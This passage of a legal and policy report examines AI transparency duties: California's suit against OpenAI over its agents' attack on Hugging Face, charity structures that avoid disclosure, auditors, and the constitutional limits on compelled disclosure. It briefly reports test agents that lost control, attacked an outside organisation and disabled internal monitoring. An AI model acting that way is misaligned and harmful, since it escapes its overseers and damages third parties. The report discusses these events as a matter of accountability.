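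Both accounts could be true, since OpenAI may have briefed officials several times and still withheld the documents they wanted. A company chooses what to present at a briefing, while a subpoena lets the state ask for records the company would prefer to leave out. OpenAI may also have good reasons to redact, since descriptions of unfixed weaknesses could help attackers. It could raise those objections in court, where a judge can read the documents privately.

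The lawsuit gives the state another way to get the records. During discovery, the stage before a trial, each side can demand documents and question witnesses under oath. Stanford law professor Daniel Ho told Myrow that this could produce "a fuller accounting of what exactly happened". He also thought a judge could order OpenAI to monitor its agents better. Myrow warned that the public may learn little if the two sides settle before trial. A settlement could still require OpenAI to report future incidents, if the state asked for that.

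The state seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, but the total will depend far more on how the court counts violations than on that rate. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000. But it could instead count misleading statements, perhaps once for each time someone received one. California persuaded a judge to count Johnson & Johnson's deceptive communications this way in an earlier case about pelvic mesh implants. The penalties, at $1,250 per violation, came to $344 million, which an appeal court later cut to $302 million. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. These could be difficult to calculate because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, not while serving customers.

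Few cases have put the OpenAI Foundation's own money at risk over the behaviour of the company's models. SB 53 doesn't apply to the Foundation, but consumer law can, and the Florida Attorney General also named it in a consumer lawsuit in June 2026. A parent organisation isn't normally liable for a subsidiary's acts, so California will have to show why the charity should pay for what the company did. It could point to the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which has an approval right over the Group. The Foundation could reply that the committee wasn't told, if that is what happened. It is also odd for an attorney general, whose job includes protecting charitable assets, to seek penalties from them. He may have named the Foundation mainly so that a court order would bind the organisation in control.

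Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI under the state's consumer protection law in August 2026, according to MLex's *OpenAI facing investigation by Alabama AG into AI-driven Hugging Face hack* (2026). Fifteen states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has begun investigating the whole industry. The FTC generally has no authority over a genuine charity, because the law that created the agency covers corporations only if they operate for their own or their members' profit. It can investigate OpenAI Group, but probably not Ai2 or the invented charity.

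OpenAI says California has singled it out "over a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". It has a point about the industry, since Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organisations during tests, but this is a weak defence against the claim that OpenAI misled people about its own precautions. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state quotes OpenAI's own reports and admissions against it, including a report from October that agents inside the company had been able to disable monitoring. Lawyers at other developers may therefore advise that it is safer to write less down. A clear legal duty to report would weaken that advice, because silence would also be risky.

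### Watchdogs and OpenAI's subpoenas

Outside groups do much of the work of comparing what developers promised with what they published. One of them, a nonprofit called the Midas Project, accused OpenAI in September 2026 of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

In its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, OpenAI said it would assess each new model and assign it a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI published no tiers for the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, said that companies are free to choose their own rules under SB 53, but "once you've set the rules, you have to follow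 through with it".

OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its work on serious risks. It described the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit particular regulations.

OpenAI could have assigned the tiers privately, and if its framework promises only to assign them, omitting the numbers may not by itself break the law. The Midas Project has a better case on loss of control, which SB 53 treats as a catastrophic risk. According to the group, the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess that risk, so OpenAI can't rely on it there. If OpenAI did assess the risk for Astra, it should have published a summary, and if it didn't, it seems to have broken its own framework.

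The Midas Project can't take this to court, because only the attorney general can seek a fine under SB 53. If each of the three releases counted as one violation, OpenAI would pay at most $3 million. The lawsuit Attorney General Bonta filed two months later was over Hugging Face.

In August 2025, while the attorneys general were reviewing the reorganisation, OpenAI subpoenaed nonprofit critics, including the Midas Project, as part of its defence against Musk. Johnston said OpenAI demanded all of his group's communications with journalists, lawmakers, former OpenAI employees and other advocacy groups. A sheriff's deputy delivered another subpoena to the home of Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, which helped draft SB 53 and had criticised the reorganisation. Calvin said OpenAI sought his messages to California lawmakers, students and former employees about the bill, according to The Decoder's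 *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company wanted to know whether competitors were behind the groups. He noted that Encode had sided with Musk early in the lawsuit and said sending a sheriff was standard procedure. It was reasonable to ask whether Musk was paying the groups. Both said he wasn't, and Johnston said he would gladly have answered that question. But messages to lawmakers about SB 53 had little to do with whether OpenAI had broken a promise to Musk. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great", though he also thought Musk was out to get the company.

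A nonprofit with a few employees may have to drop other projects to do this kind of legal work, which a large company can easily afford. The demand for messages from former employees may do more lasting damage. Bonta's office has asked anyone with relevant information about OpenAI to come forward, and former employees often take what they know to groups like these first. They may hesitate if they think OpenAI's lawyers could read their messages.

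## How could an organisation avoid the duties or file a report that says little?

Attorneys general and watchdogs can act only on duties that apply, and a charity can often arrange its work so that the duties don't apply. Most of these arrangements are legal and have ordinary business reasons. For example, OpenAI created its for-profit subsidiary because it needed investors, and the loss of public accounts was a side effect.

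### Moving the work into a company

If a charity is the sole owner of a limited liability company, the IRS normally treats the company as part of the charity, and the charity reports the company's spending on its own Form 990. If outside investors become part-owners, or the company chooses to be taxed as a corporation, most of that spending no longer appears on the form. The form then shows the charity's stake in the company and some of the dealings between them.

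There can be several companies between the charity and the AI work. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with SB 53 and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for complying with the Code. The Irish company's directors oversee the risks for European purposes.

The remedy is to require a charity to report on every frontier developer in its group that it controls. The Illinois General Assembly has already drafted a suitable definition of an affiliate, which covers control "directly or indirectly, through one or more intermediaries" and so applies however many entities sit between the charity and the developer. At present the state AI laws use affiliates only to add up revenue. A charity rule would also have to define control by the power to appoint directors, because a test based on majority ownership would miss the OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake.

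Group-wide reporting would duplicate some of the company's own reports, but the charity could link to those and write only about how it supervises the company. A greater risk is that a charity might give up control of the company to escape the duty, which would leave the public worse off than before.

### Selling or converting the charity's assets

A charity can't hand its assets to private owners, but it can sell them at a fair price. A California charity must generally tell the attorney general 20 days before it disposes of substantially all its assets. If it has any assets, it also needs the attorney general's written approval to become a business corporation. After a charity disposes of more than 25% of its net assets, federal rules require it to report their market value, how it worked out that value and who received them, in Schedule N of Form 990. Insiders who paid less than a fair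 price owe a federal tax of 25% of the difference.

These rules protect the charity's money but not the public's access to information about the model. Suppose the invented charity sold its finished model to a start-up for $200 million before releasing it. The state AI laws apply to a person who trains a frontier model, and the start-up didn't train one, so it could offer the model to the public and argue that it had no duty to publish a transparency report. The charity trained the model but wouldn't be deploying it. The start-up's argument would be weaker if it had merged with the charity, since a merged company normally inherits both sides' obligations.

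Lawmakers could close this gap by making the duties follow the model to whoever acquires it. They would have to decide when a modified model becomes a new one, and could borrow the European guideline, which sets the threshold at one third of the original computation, or 4 × 10²⁵ operations for this model. The charity would bear some of the cost. If the start-up expected the duties to cost it $5 million, it would probably offer about $195 million, leaving the charity less to spend on its purpose.

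OpenAI's agreements with the two states seem to have a similar gap. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval for six kinds of action, including selling or merging material assets and creating new shares that can vote for directors. The attorneys general get 21 days' notice of fewer actions, and a sale of material assets is included only if it also changes who controls the Group. The Group could therefore sell an important model with the Foundation's approval, and the states might not hear of it until a regular meeting. Not For Private Gain proposes that the Foundation publish any approvals it gives for a public sale of shares. A general rule could require it to publish all its approvals, with a delay for deals still under negotiation.

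### Working inside another charity

If a project has a fiscal sponsor, as Epoch AI did in its early years, its finances appear only within the sponsor's totals. Bruce Dubinsky, a forensic accountant, told a House Ways and Means Committee hearing in February 2026 that this produces "little meaningful transparency", according to Leddy's *Unveiling Nonprofit Funding Via Form 990 Reform*. He proposed adding a check box for fiscal sponsors to Form 990, with further questions for those that tick it. Another witness, Scott Walter of the Capital Research Center, suggested that sponsors list each project with its principal officer, start and end dates, revenue, expenses and assets.

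The committee was worried about foreign money, not AI, but Walter's list would have let readers follow Epoch AI's finances from the beginning. The list would create a lot of paperwork for sponsors with hundreds of small projects, and could expose people who work on unpopular causes to harassment. A narrower rule could require separate accounts only for projects that train or test frontier models.

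Using a fiscal sponsor to avoid duties under the AI laws can instead add to them. The sponsor would usually be the developer, as a university is for its laboratory, and all its revenue would count towards the large-developer threshold. If the invented charity moved its work and its $80 million a year into a sponsor with $450 million, the combined $530 million would make the sponsor a large developer the following year.

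### Staying below the thresholds

The state laws count the computation used to train a model, but not the computation it uses to answer questions. A developer could stay below the threshold by stopping training at 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations, then let the model work longer on each answer, which often improves its results on hard problems. Lawmakers could add a second test that also covers any model that performs as well as one the law already covers. Developers would then have to compare their models to find out whether the law applied to them, and some would be tempted to test less thoroughly to avoid being covered.

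The laws are based on revenue from the previous calendar year, so a charity that received a single gift of $600 million in January 2027 wouldn't become a large developer until January 2028, and could train and release a model in between. Lawmakers could count the current year's revenue as well, but a charity might then become a large developer in the middle of a training run, with nobody ready to write a risk framework. A grace period of a few months would give it time to prepare one.

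### Moving abroad

Moving abroad does little to avoid the AI laws, because they apply based on where people can use the model rather than where its developer is based. To avoid them, a foreign charity would have to keep its model away from people in the places with these laws, which it couldn't do reliably if anyone could download the model.

An organisation can avoid Form 990 more easily by starting abroad than by moving there later. A charity founded and run in another country, with no income from the United States, generally doesn't file the form, although American donors usually can't deduct their gifts to it. An existing American charity can't simply move its assets abroad, because they remain bound to its charitable purpose and the attorney general can go to court to protect them.

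Lawmakers could require a departing charity to publish a final report, and foreign developers to appoint a local representative to receive legal demands. Some foreign nonprofits that give their models away would probably block American users to avoid the expense. A state would also struggle to collect a fine from an organisation with no property in the country.

### Complete reports that reveal little

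A developer can meet every reporting duty and still tell the public very little. For example, a large developer could write that it "assessed catastrophic risks with leading experts, using industry best practice, and found them acceptable". All of that might be true, but a reader wouldn't learn which risks were assessed, whether the experts agreed, or what the developer would have found unacceptable.

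Numbers in a report help only if they measure the right thing. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI said it would rewrite its Preparedness Framework and monitor its models more closely, using about 20% more computation, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. That increase is substantial and a sign that OpenAI takes the problem seriously, but the public would learn more from knowing how many of the 80 or so losses of control the new monitoring would have caught.

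Test results that outsiders can't reproduce have a similar weakness. If a developer reports that its model solved 12% of a private set of hacking tasks, readers can't tell whether the tasks were easy or hard. A law could require the kind of detail in the invented charity's example report, along with the previous model's score on the same tasks. These requirements would go out of date quickly, so an agency would have to revise them. Checking the scores without publishing the tasks would require an independent body to hold a copy and run the tests itself.

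### OpenAI's two frameworks

Not For Private Gain's complaint that the Frontier Governance Framework is a weaker version of the Preparedness Framework is partly right. The main differences are these:

| Subject | OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (2026) | Stronger promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident | Newer |
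| Kinds of risk | Biological and chemical, cyber, AI that improves itself; others under study | Adds nuclear and radiological weapons, harmful manipulation and wider loss of control | Newer |
| Most dangerous models | Halt development until OpenAI has specified suitable safeguards | No halt; OpenAI won't release a model if it finds the remaining risk unacceptable | Older |
| Use inside the company | Covers important agents that only OpenAI uses | Covers internal use "in some cases" | Older |
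| Outside testing | If OpenAI thinks a model needs it, and "when available and feasible" | OpenAI "may" seek outside input | Older, slightly |
| A competitor takes more risk | OpenAI may relax its safeguards, on conditions | No such provision | Newer |

The halt is the most important difference. OpenAI describes the highest level of cyber capability in almost the same words in both documents. In essence, a model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Astra has reached that level, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. Under the older framework, that triggers the halt. Under the newer one, it has no fixed consequence, and OpenAI decides case by case whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

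The difference on internal use also matters, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing. OpenAI's newer framework covers models inside the company only for risks from "circumventing oversight mechanisms". SB 53 requires large developers to address catastrophic risk from internal use in general and gives evading oversight as one example, but OpenAI seems to have treated that example as the whole requirement.

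But the older framework is less firm than the critics suggest. OpenAI can end the halt by specifying safeguards, which no outsider has to approve. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends whether a model is safe enough, but OpenAI's leadership decides. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the framework doesn't discuss the details of its capability tests. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Daniell and colleagues, 2025) examines which actions the document demands, allows or discourages, and reaches the conclusion in its title.

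OpenAI's newer framework covers more risks, but it covers some of them in little detail. It sets no levels for harmful manipulation and calls most of its levels for loss of control exploratory. OpenAI also promises to use risk tiers only "where appropriate and practicable". That phrase is a better answer to the Midas Project's complaint about missing tiers than the one OpenAI gave in public.

OpenAI named only the newer document as its framework under SB 53, so California probably can't use that law to fine it for breaking promises in the older one. Lawmakers could require a developer's legal framework to include every safety commitment it has published elsewhere, but that would give developers a reason to publish fewer of them. For example, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes how it isolates and monitors models inside the company. Its lawyers might have shortened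 that account if OpenAI could be fined for failing to do what it described.

### What an auditor would check

Akerman points out that California and New York have no clear way to verify that developers follow their own frameworks. Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after they become large if that is later. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor must have technical expertise and assess the developer's internal controls. The law firm Wilson Sonsini adds that the developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. An auditor could therefore see an alarming test result that the developer had redacted or left out of a summary.

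The public would see much less. Crowell & Moring reports that the developer has to publish only a "high-level summary" of the audit, within 30 days of receiving it.

The law firms describe the audit's scope differently. Crowell & Moring says auditors will examine a model's risks and the measures against them. DLA Piper (2026) quotes a narrower requirement from the law, an audit of compliance with its section on frameworks. On that reading, the auditor mainly checks whether the developer kept its promises, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives the standard as whether it "substantially complied". An auditor couldn't fault OpenAI for consulting no outside experts, because OpenAI said only that it "may" consult them. But if the Preparedness Framework were the legal document, the auditor could check whether OpenAI had stopped developing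 Astra, and for how long.

Auditors could do more if they had a common standard for judging whether a framework was adequate. An early version of California's SB 813 would have created a state commission to write minimum and advanced standards, according to a California Assembly analysis. The version that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 drops the commission and gives a state agency until 2028 to work out how to designate expert auditors, or "independent verification organizations". Developers do not have to hire one, but the final text (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) makes an audit relevant, though not conclusive, evidence in a lawsuit over harm, which may persuade some developers to pay for an audit.

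Newsom signed AB 1405 the same day. It creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, CIO Dive reports. A March 2026 draft, summarised in AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*, banned conflicts of interest and put a state agency in charge of misconduct reports.

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. A yearly auditor mostly reads records of past decisions, but an embedded evaluator could be present when staff make decisions. An evaluator at OpenAI in June might have questioned the advice that there was no need to stop the tests. But the pledges are voluntary, and a company that can remove an evaluator has some influence over what the evaluator writes. The public would benefit much more if evaluators could publish their findings without the company's approval.

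### Who pays the auditors

Some of the people best able to test frontier models work at nonprofits such as METR. SB 813 lets nonprofits act as auditors, and it lets auditors charge the developers they assess as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, by the law firm McDermott, describes a similar rule in Illinois, where an auditor can have no financial interest in the developer apart from its fee. Companies pay their accountants in the same way. But a nonprofit can also receive grants, which these rules cover less clearly.

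Suppose a testing charity has an income of $10 million, including $1 million for auditing OpenAI Group and a $4 million grant from the OpenAI Foundation. Half of its income then comes from OpenAI entities, but only a tenth is an audit fee. It isn't clear whether Illinois would treat the grant as a financial interest in the developer. California's law is a little better because it requires the agency to consider whether an auditor depends on the developer's affiliates for its operations or management. The public copy of the charity's Form 990 wouldn't name the donor, but the Foundation's return would list the grant.

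SB 813 also requires designated auditors to report every year on changes in their funding that affect their independence. An auditor that had relied on the same developer for funding for ten years would have no change to report. The agency could fix this by asking applicants to name all their major funders and publishing the answers.

A tester funded by individual donors can still have an indirect financial tie to a developer. Jaan Tallinn, a major donor to AI safety groups, led an early round of investment in Anthropic. A tester funded by such a donor may be fair to Anthropic's competitors, but readers should know about the connection. Testers also depend on developers for early access to models, and may worry about losing it after a harsh report.

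Limiting the share of an auditor's income that can come from any one developer would help keep the auditor independent. Under the accounting profession's international ethics code, a firm's independence is threatened when one large audit client provides more than 15% of its fees. An AI auditor funded entirely by developers' fees would need at least seven clients to stay within 15%, and fewer than seven frontier developers may be willing to hire it. It might be better for developers to pay into a common fund and for a state agency to choose the auditors and pay them from it. The agency would need staff who could recognise a good auditor, and developers would have to open their records to auditors they hadn't chosen.

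### Employees and directors

Employees may know that a report is misleading long before an auditor does. In California, staff who work on serious safety risks can sue an employer that retaliates against them for reporting a danger, and can recover their lawyers' fees, according to Wilson Sonsini. Illinois requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel, with monthly updates for the employee and quarterly summaries for officers and directors. California's SB 53 has much the same requirements, although Davis Wright Tremaine presents Illinois as going further. Illinois also lets these employees use the attorney general's Workplace Rights Hotline. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions.

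The quarterly summaries go to the developer's directors, not to those of a charity that controls it. Most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors would probably see them anyway because they also sit on the Group's board. If the two boards shared fewer directors, as the critics want, fewer of the charity's directors would learn what employees had reported. A rule could require the developer to send the summaries to the charity's board too, but each additional reader makes it more likely that someone will guess who complained.

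Employees also need something to compare a public report with. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's staff can ask for a summary of a model's test results and the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. OpenAI makes no such promise in the newer framework. Outside testers have less protection because the state laws protect a developer's own employees. If a METR researcher found that a developer had misreported a result, what the researcher could disclose would depend on METR's contract.

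Sworn statements could make directors more careful. The chief executives and chief financial officers of American public companies already have to certify their financial reports. A charity's directors could swear to how often they met, which test results they received and when, and whether they asked for a delay. Zico Kolter's testimony about OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee shows that testimony under oath can reveal facts OpenAI hadn't published. Swearing to an opinion is less useful, because a director who calls a risk "acceptable" commits perjury only if they don't believe it.

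A director could also swear in good faith to a false report if staff had kept the truth from the board. The sworn statement should therefore list the documents the directors relied on, so that an employee who knew of others could tell the attorney general what was missing. Many charity directors serve part time without pay, and some would resign rather than risk prosecution. The OpenAI Foundation would probably find replacements easily, but a small charity might not.

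## Can a government lawfully compel these disclosures?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits when a government can force people to speak, so it would apply to a rule that made charity directors swear to what they knew. Governments can still require some statements, such as company accounts and lists of ingredients on food. But courts are much stricter when the government makes someone give an opinion than when it makes a seller state a fact. No court appears to have decided whether SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315 is constitutional, so the best guides are cases about lawyers, fundraisers, social media and greenhouse gases.

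### The tests courts use

Judges begin by choosing a test, and the choice often decides the case. The tests run from the most lenient to the strictest:

| Test | What it usually covers | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* | Factual, uncontroversial information about what a business offers | The rule is reasonably related to a legitimate aim and isn't unduly burdensome |
| Intermediate scrutiny | Other commercial speech | The rule directly serves a substantial aim and goes little further than it needs to |
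| Exacting scrutiny | Demands for the names of donors or members | The rule is closely related to an important aim and narrowly tailored to it |
| Strict scrutiny | Opinions and other noncommercial speech | The rule is the least restrictive way to achieve a compelling aim |

The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, placed newspaper advertisements aimed at women injured by the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device. He promised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees but didn't mention that they might still owe court costs. The US Supreme Court let Ohio discipline him for the omission, because a business has little constitutional interest in withholding plain facts about its own services.

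The facts must also be uncontroversial. In 2018 the Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer* to a California law that made pregnancy clinics, many of them opposed to abortion, post a notice about free and low-cost abortions from the state. The notice was accurate, but it described the state's services rather than the clinics' own, and it concerned abortion, a highly disputed subject.

### Whether a charity's speech is commercial

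The two most lenient tests apply only to commercial speech, and charities have a good argument that much of their speech isn't commercial. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Supreme Court considered a North Carolina law that required professional fundraisers to tell potential donors, before asking for money, what share of their collections over the past year had reached charities. The fundraisers worked for pay, but the Court found the commercial part of their speech inseparable from the charities' message and gave all of the speech full protection. It worried that a donor who heard a low percentage would hang up before learning why a small or unpopular charity had high costs.

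The Court also said that North Carolina could publish the fundraisers' financial filings itself, which helps the legal case for disclosure rules for AI charities. A state that made the invented charity name its computing supplier in every appeal for donations would be repeating North Carolina's mistake. If the charity instead listed its large contracts in a yearly filing, and the state published it online, that would be much closer to the approach the Court preferred.

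*Riley* concerned requests for money. Courts disagree about whether a charity's advertising is commercial when what it offers is free. In 2017 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, held that a pregnancy clinic's advertising for free services was commercial. The court reasoned that the services had a market value and that attracting clients helped the clinic raise money. A year later the Fourth Circuit, which covers Maryland and Virginia, held the opposite for a similar clinic in Baltimore. It found that a free service the clinic offered for religious reasons was not a commercial transaction.

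A charity that lets people download its model for free could rely on the Baltimore decision. California could answer that the model competes with paid ones and that a popular model attracts grants. OpenAI Group would have a much weaker claim, because it sells access to its models. The OpenAI Foundation might have the best claim of the three. A report on how its directors supervised the Group wouldn't describe anything the Foundation offers to customers, so a state would probably have to defend requiring the report as part of its supervision of charities.

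### Test results and opinions about risk

The Ninth Circuit has been most sceptical of laws that make companies evaluate something. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), it considered a California law that required large social media companies to tell the attorney general twice a year whether they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and how they handled posts in each. The judges held that these parts of the law were probably unconstitutional, because a company couldn't answer without revealing its view of a political dispute. California later agreed not to enforce them.

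A month earlier, in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the same court had blocked a duty to assess whether online services might expose children to harmful content. The court applied strict scrutiny even though companies would have given those assessments to the state in confidence, so a state can't assume that confidentiality will protect such a duty from challenge.

The closest comparison for AI reports is a ruling from 9 November 2026 on two California climate laws. One requires companies with more than $1 billion in revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions. The other requires companies with more than $500 million to describe the financial risks that climate change poses to them. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026) explains how the judges divided the duties:

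| Duty | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Report emissions from the company's own operations and the energy it buys | California can enforce it for now | Factual commercial speech; passes intermediate scrutiny |
| Report emissions by suppliers and customers | Probably unconstitutional | Too far removed from the company's own business |
| Report climate-related financial risks | Probably unconstitutional | Requires predictive, subjective and possibly ideological judgements |

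Requiring a developer to report capability test results resembles requiring a company to report its own emissions. "The model never gained full control of the network in 60 attempts" is a fact about the developer's product, even if experts disagree about what it proves. The amount of training computation and the date a test agent reached the internet are also such facts. Requiring a developer to report what strangers did with a downloaded model would be more like requiring a company to report its customers' emissions.

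The risk assessment is much more open to legal challenge. When a large developer summarises its assessment of catastrophic risk under SB 53, it makes a prediction that depends on judgement, as companies did in their climate risk reports. California could point out that SB 53 lets developers set their own thresholds, and that nobody favours the mass deaths and billion-dollar losses it covers. But people disagree, increasingly along political lines, about how likely AI is to cause such harms.

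The state might win even under strict scrutiny, since preventing mass deaths is about as compelling an aim as a government can have. It would have more difficulty showing that nothing less intrusive would work. A developer could argue that the state should test the models itself, and the state would have to explain that it lacks the staff, the computers and often the access.

Careful drafting could avoid some of this. Lawfare argues that AI transparency laws remain viable but that drafting matters more than many policymakers assume. In the invented charity's report, the thresholds, the scores and the 7–2 board vote are facts, but "we judge severe harm unlikely" and the board's explanation of why the release serves its mission are opinions. Requiring that explanation is therefore one of the legally riskiest proposals. A legislature could instead require a charity to publish any assessment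 it has made, or state that it has made none. That would compel less opinion, but a charity could choose not to assess the risk and truthfully report that it had made no assessment.

### xAI's challenge to California

The Ninth Circuit is considering its first major case on AI disclosure. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish a high-level summary of the data used to train AI systems they offer in the state. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 29 December 2025. According to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, xAI argued that the law compels speech, destroys the value of its trade secrets and is too vague.

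On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI training data law, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). He found that xAI hadn't shown it was likely to win, but he didn't rule that the law is constitutional. The appeal judges heard the case on 18 November. They seemed sceptical of xAI and cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, according to *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026). The climate decision helps California only in part, since the judges in that case rejected two of the three main duties. The appeal court had published no decision in xAI's case by 28 November, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026).

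According to Transformer, the test the judges choose could also affect SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. xAI wants strict scrutiny, which would put many disclosure laws at risk. Judge Bernal applied an intermediate test. California and LASST, the group that sued OpenAI over Hugging Face, want a more lenient one. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public needs greater transparency into how generative AI systems are built* also argues that governments need substantial leeway to require accurate information about commercial products.

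A win for California would mostly protect duties to report facts, because AB 2013 requires developers to describe their training data, which involves no prediction. The judges could uphold the law and leave the constitutionality of risk assessments as uncertain as it is now. xAI's trade secret argument is also weaker against SB 53, which allows developers to redact such secrets.

### Donors' names

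Courts protect donors' names because people may stop supporting an unpopular group if they fear that an official, an employer or a hostile neighbour will find out. The Supreme Court recognised this in 1958, after segregated Alabama demanded the membership list of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation.

In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Court applied the principle to charity regulation. California required charities to send it the list of major donors that they file with the IRS. The state said it needed the lists to detect fraud, but its investigators seldom used them. The state had also promised to keep the lists confidential, but accidentally put nearly 2,000 online. The Court voted six to three to strike down the requirement for every charity, including those whose donors had nothing to fear from disclosure. It suggested that California could ask for a list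 when investigating a particular charity.

Targeted requests can also fail. In April 2026 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for First Choice, a Christian pregnancy centre in New Jersey whose donors' names the attorney general had subpoenaed. Reason's *The Supreme Court Protected Donor Privacy. The IRS Didn't Get the Memo* (2026), written by a group that litigates against donor reporting, explains that a charity can now challenge such a demand in federal court immediately, without waiting for a state court to order it to comply. An attorney general who wanted to know who paid for the invented charity's safety tests might therefore have to defend the request in court before seeing any names.

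These cases make it risky to require the charity to name the chip maker that gave it $1.5 million. They may also protect the cloud company, whose free computing is a gift in the ordinary sense. A state would have a stronger legal case for asking about the contract, such as whether a supplier of more than half of the charity's computing can end the arrangement and whether it also sells AI models. Readers could then judge most of the conflict of interest without knowing the supplier's name. The state could also argue that a company negotiating for early access is a business partner and needs much less protection than an individual who supports an unpopular cause.

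American law is inconsistent about donors' privacy. Private foundations must publish the names of their large contributors, but public charities don't have to. Europe also limits donor disclosure. In 2020 the EU's highest court ruled against a Hungarian law that made civil society groups register and publish information about their foreign donors.

### Whether tax exemption can come with conditions

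The IRS has a defence that California lacked. The government argues that because charities choose to apply for tax exemption, it may ask who deducts gifts to them. In the 2021 case, the Supreme Court left room for this argument by noting that taxes and exemptions might raise different issues from a rule that could stop a charity from operating in California.

The Buckeye Institute, an Ohio think tank, has tested the argument in court. According to FIRE's *Buckeye Institute v. Internal Revenue Service*, the trial judge decided that donor reporting to the IRS had to pass exacting scrutiny, but let the government appeal that choice of test before deciding the case. On 25 November 2026, a divided panel of the Sixth Circuit sided with the IRS. The majority reasoned that Congress's constitutional power over spending extends to overseeing tax deductions, according to Beihl's *In Free Speech v. Dark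 Money Disclosure Case About Large Nonprofit Donors* (2026).

The decision binds federal courts only in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, and the Supreme Court may ultimately decide the question. A conservative youth group has brought a similar case in Washington, D.C., arguing that a contractor's theft of donor records proved the IRS can't protect them (Lucero, 2026, *IRS Donor Disclosure Rule Unconstitutional, Group Says*). Eighteen states that supported Buckeye made a similar argument. The Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads 18 States in Protecting First Amendment Rights* (2025) counts more than a dozen leaks and hacks of donor lists between 2010 and 2022.

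Before the Sixth Circuit ruled on donor lists, Roger Colinvaux, a law professor at the Catholic University of America, warned that a win for Buckeye would invite challenges to other parts of Form 990. TaxProf Blog's *Updates on Efforts to Improve Nonprofit Transparency* (2026) quotes his comments. The court's decision makes such challenges harder and would also help Congress defend new questions about AI on the form.

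There are limits on the conditions Congress can attach to tax benefits and grants. In 1958 the Supreme Court stopped California from denying a property tax exemption to veterans who refused to sign a loyalty oath. In 1983 it let Congress deny tax-deductible gifts to charities that lobby substantially, because Congress didn't have to subsidise lobbying. A 2013 case about grants to fight AIDS made the limit clearer. The government can decide what its money pays for, but it couldn't require grant recipients to adopt a policy opposing prostitution.

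Under that distinction, a government may ask a charity how much it spent on training models, or what it received from a company it controls, because these questions concern the use of subsidised assets. Requiring the charity to declare that advanced AI is dangerous would be like requiring the oath. A duty to assess the risks of the charity's own models falls between these two cases. The tax argument wouldn't help California defend SB 53, which applies whether or not a developer has a tax exemption.

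OpenAI's duties under its agreements with California and Delaware have a different legal basis, because OpenAI accepted them. It could argue that it had little choice because the states could have delayed its reorganisation. That would be difficult to argue, since OpenAI negotiated for nearly a year and received what it wanted in return.

### Which duties would survive

On the present cases, these are the likely prospects of each duty if a state imposed it on a nonprofit:

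| Duty | Prospects | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Test methods and scores, training computation, incidents | Good | Whether a free model counts as commercial |
| Related companies, stakes and contract terms | Good | Whether the state asks for more than it uses |
| Whether a model crossed the developer's own threshold | Fairly good | Whether the law also makes the developer set a threshold |
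| Summary of catastrophic risk | Doubtful | Whether the aim is strong enough to pass strict scrutiny |
| Board's reasons for releasing a model | Doubtful | Whether supervision of charities justifies the question |
| Donors' names | Poor for a state; better for the IRS | Whether other courts follow the Sixth Circuit |

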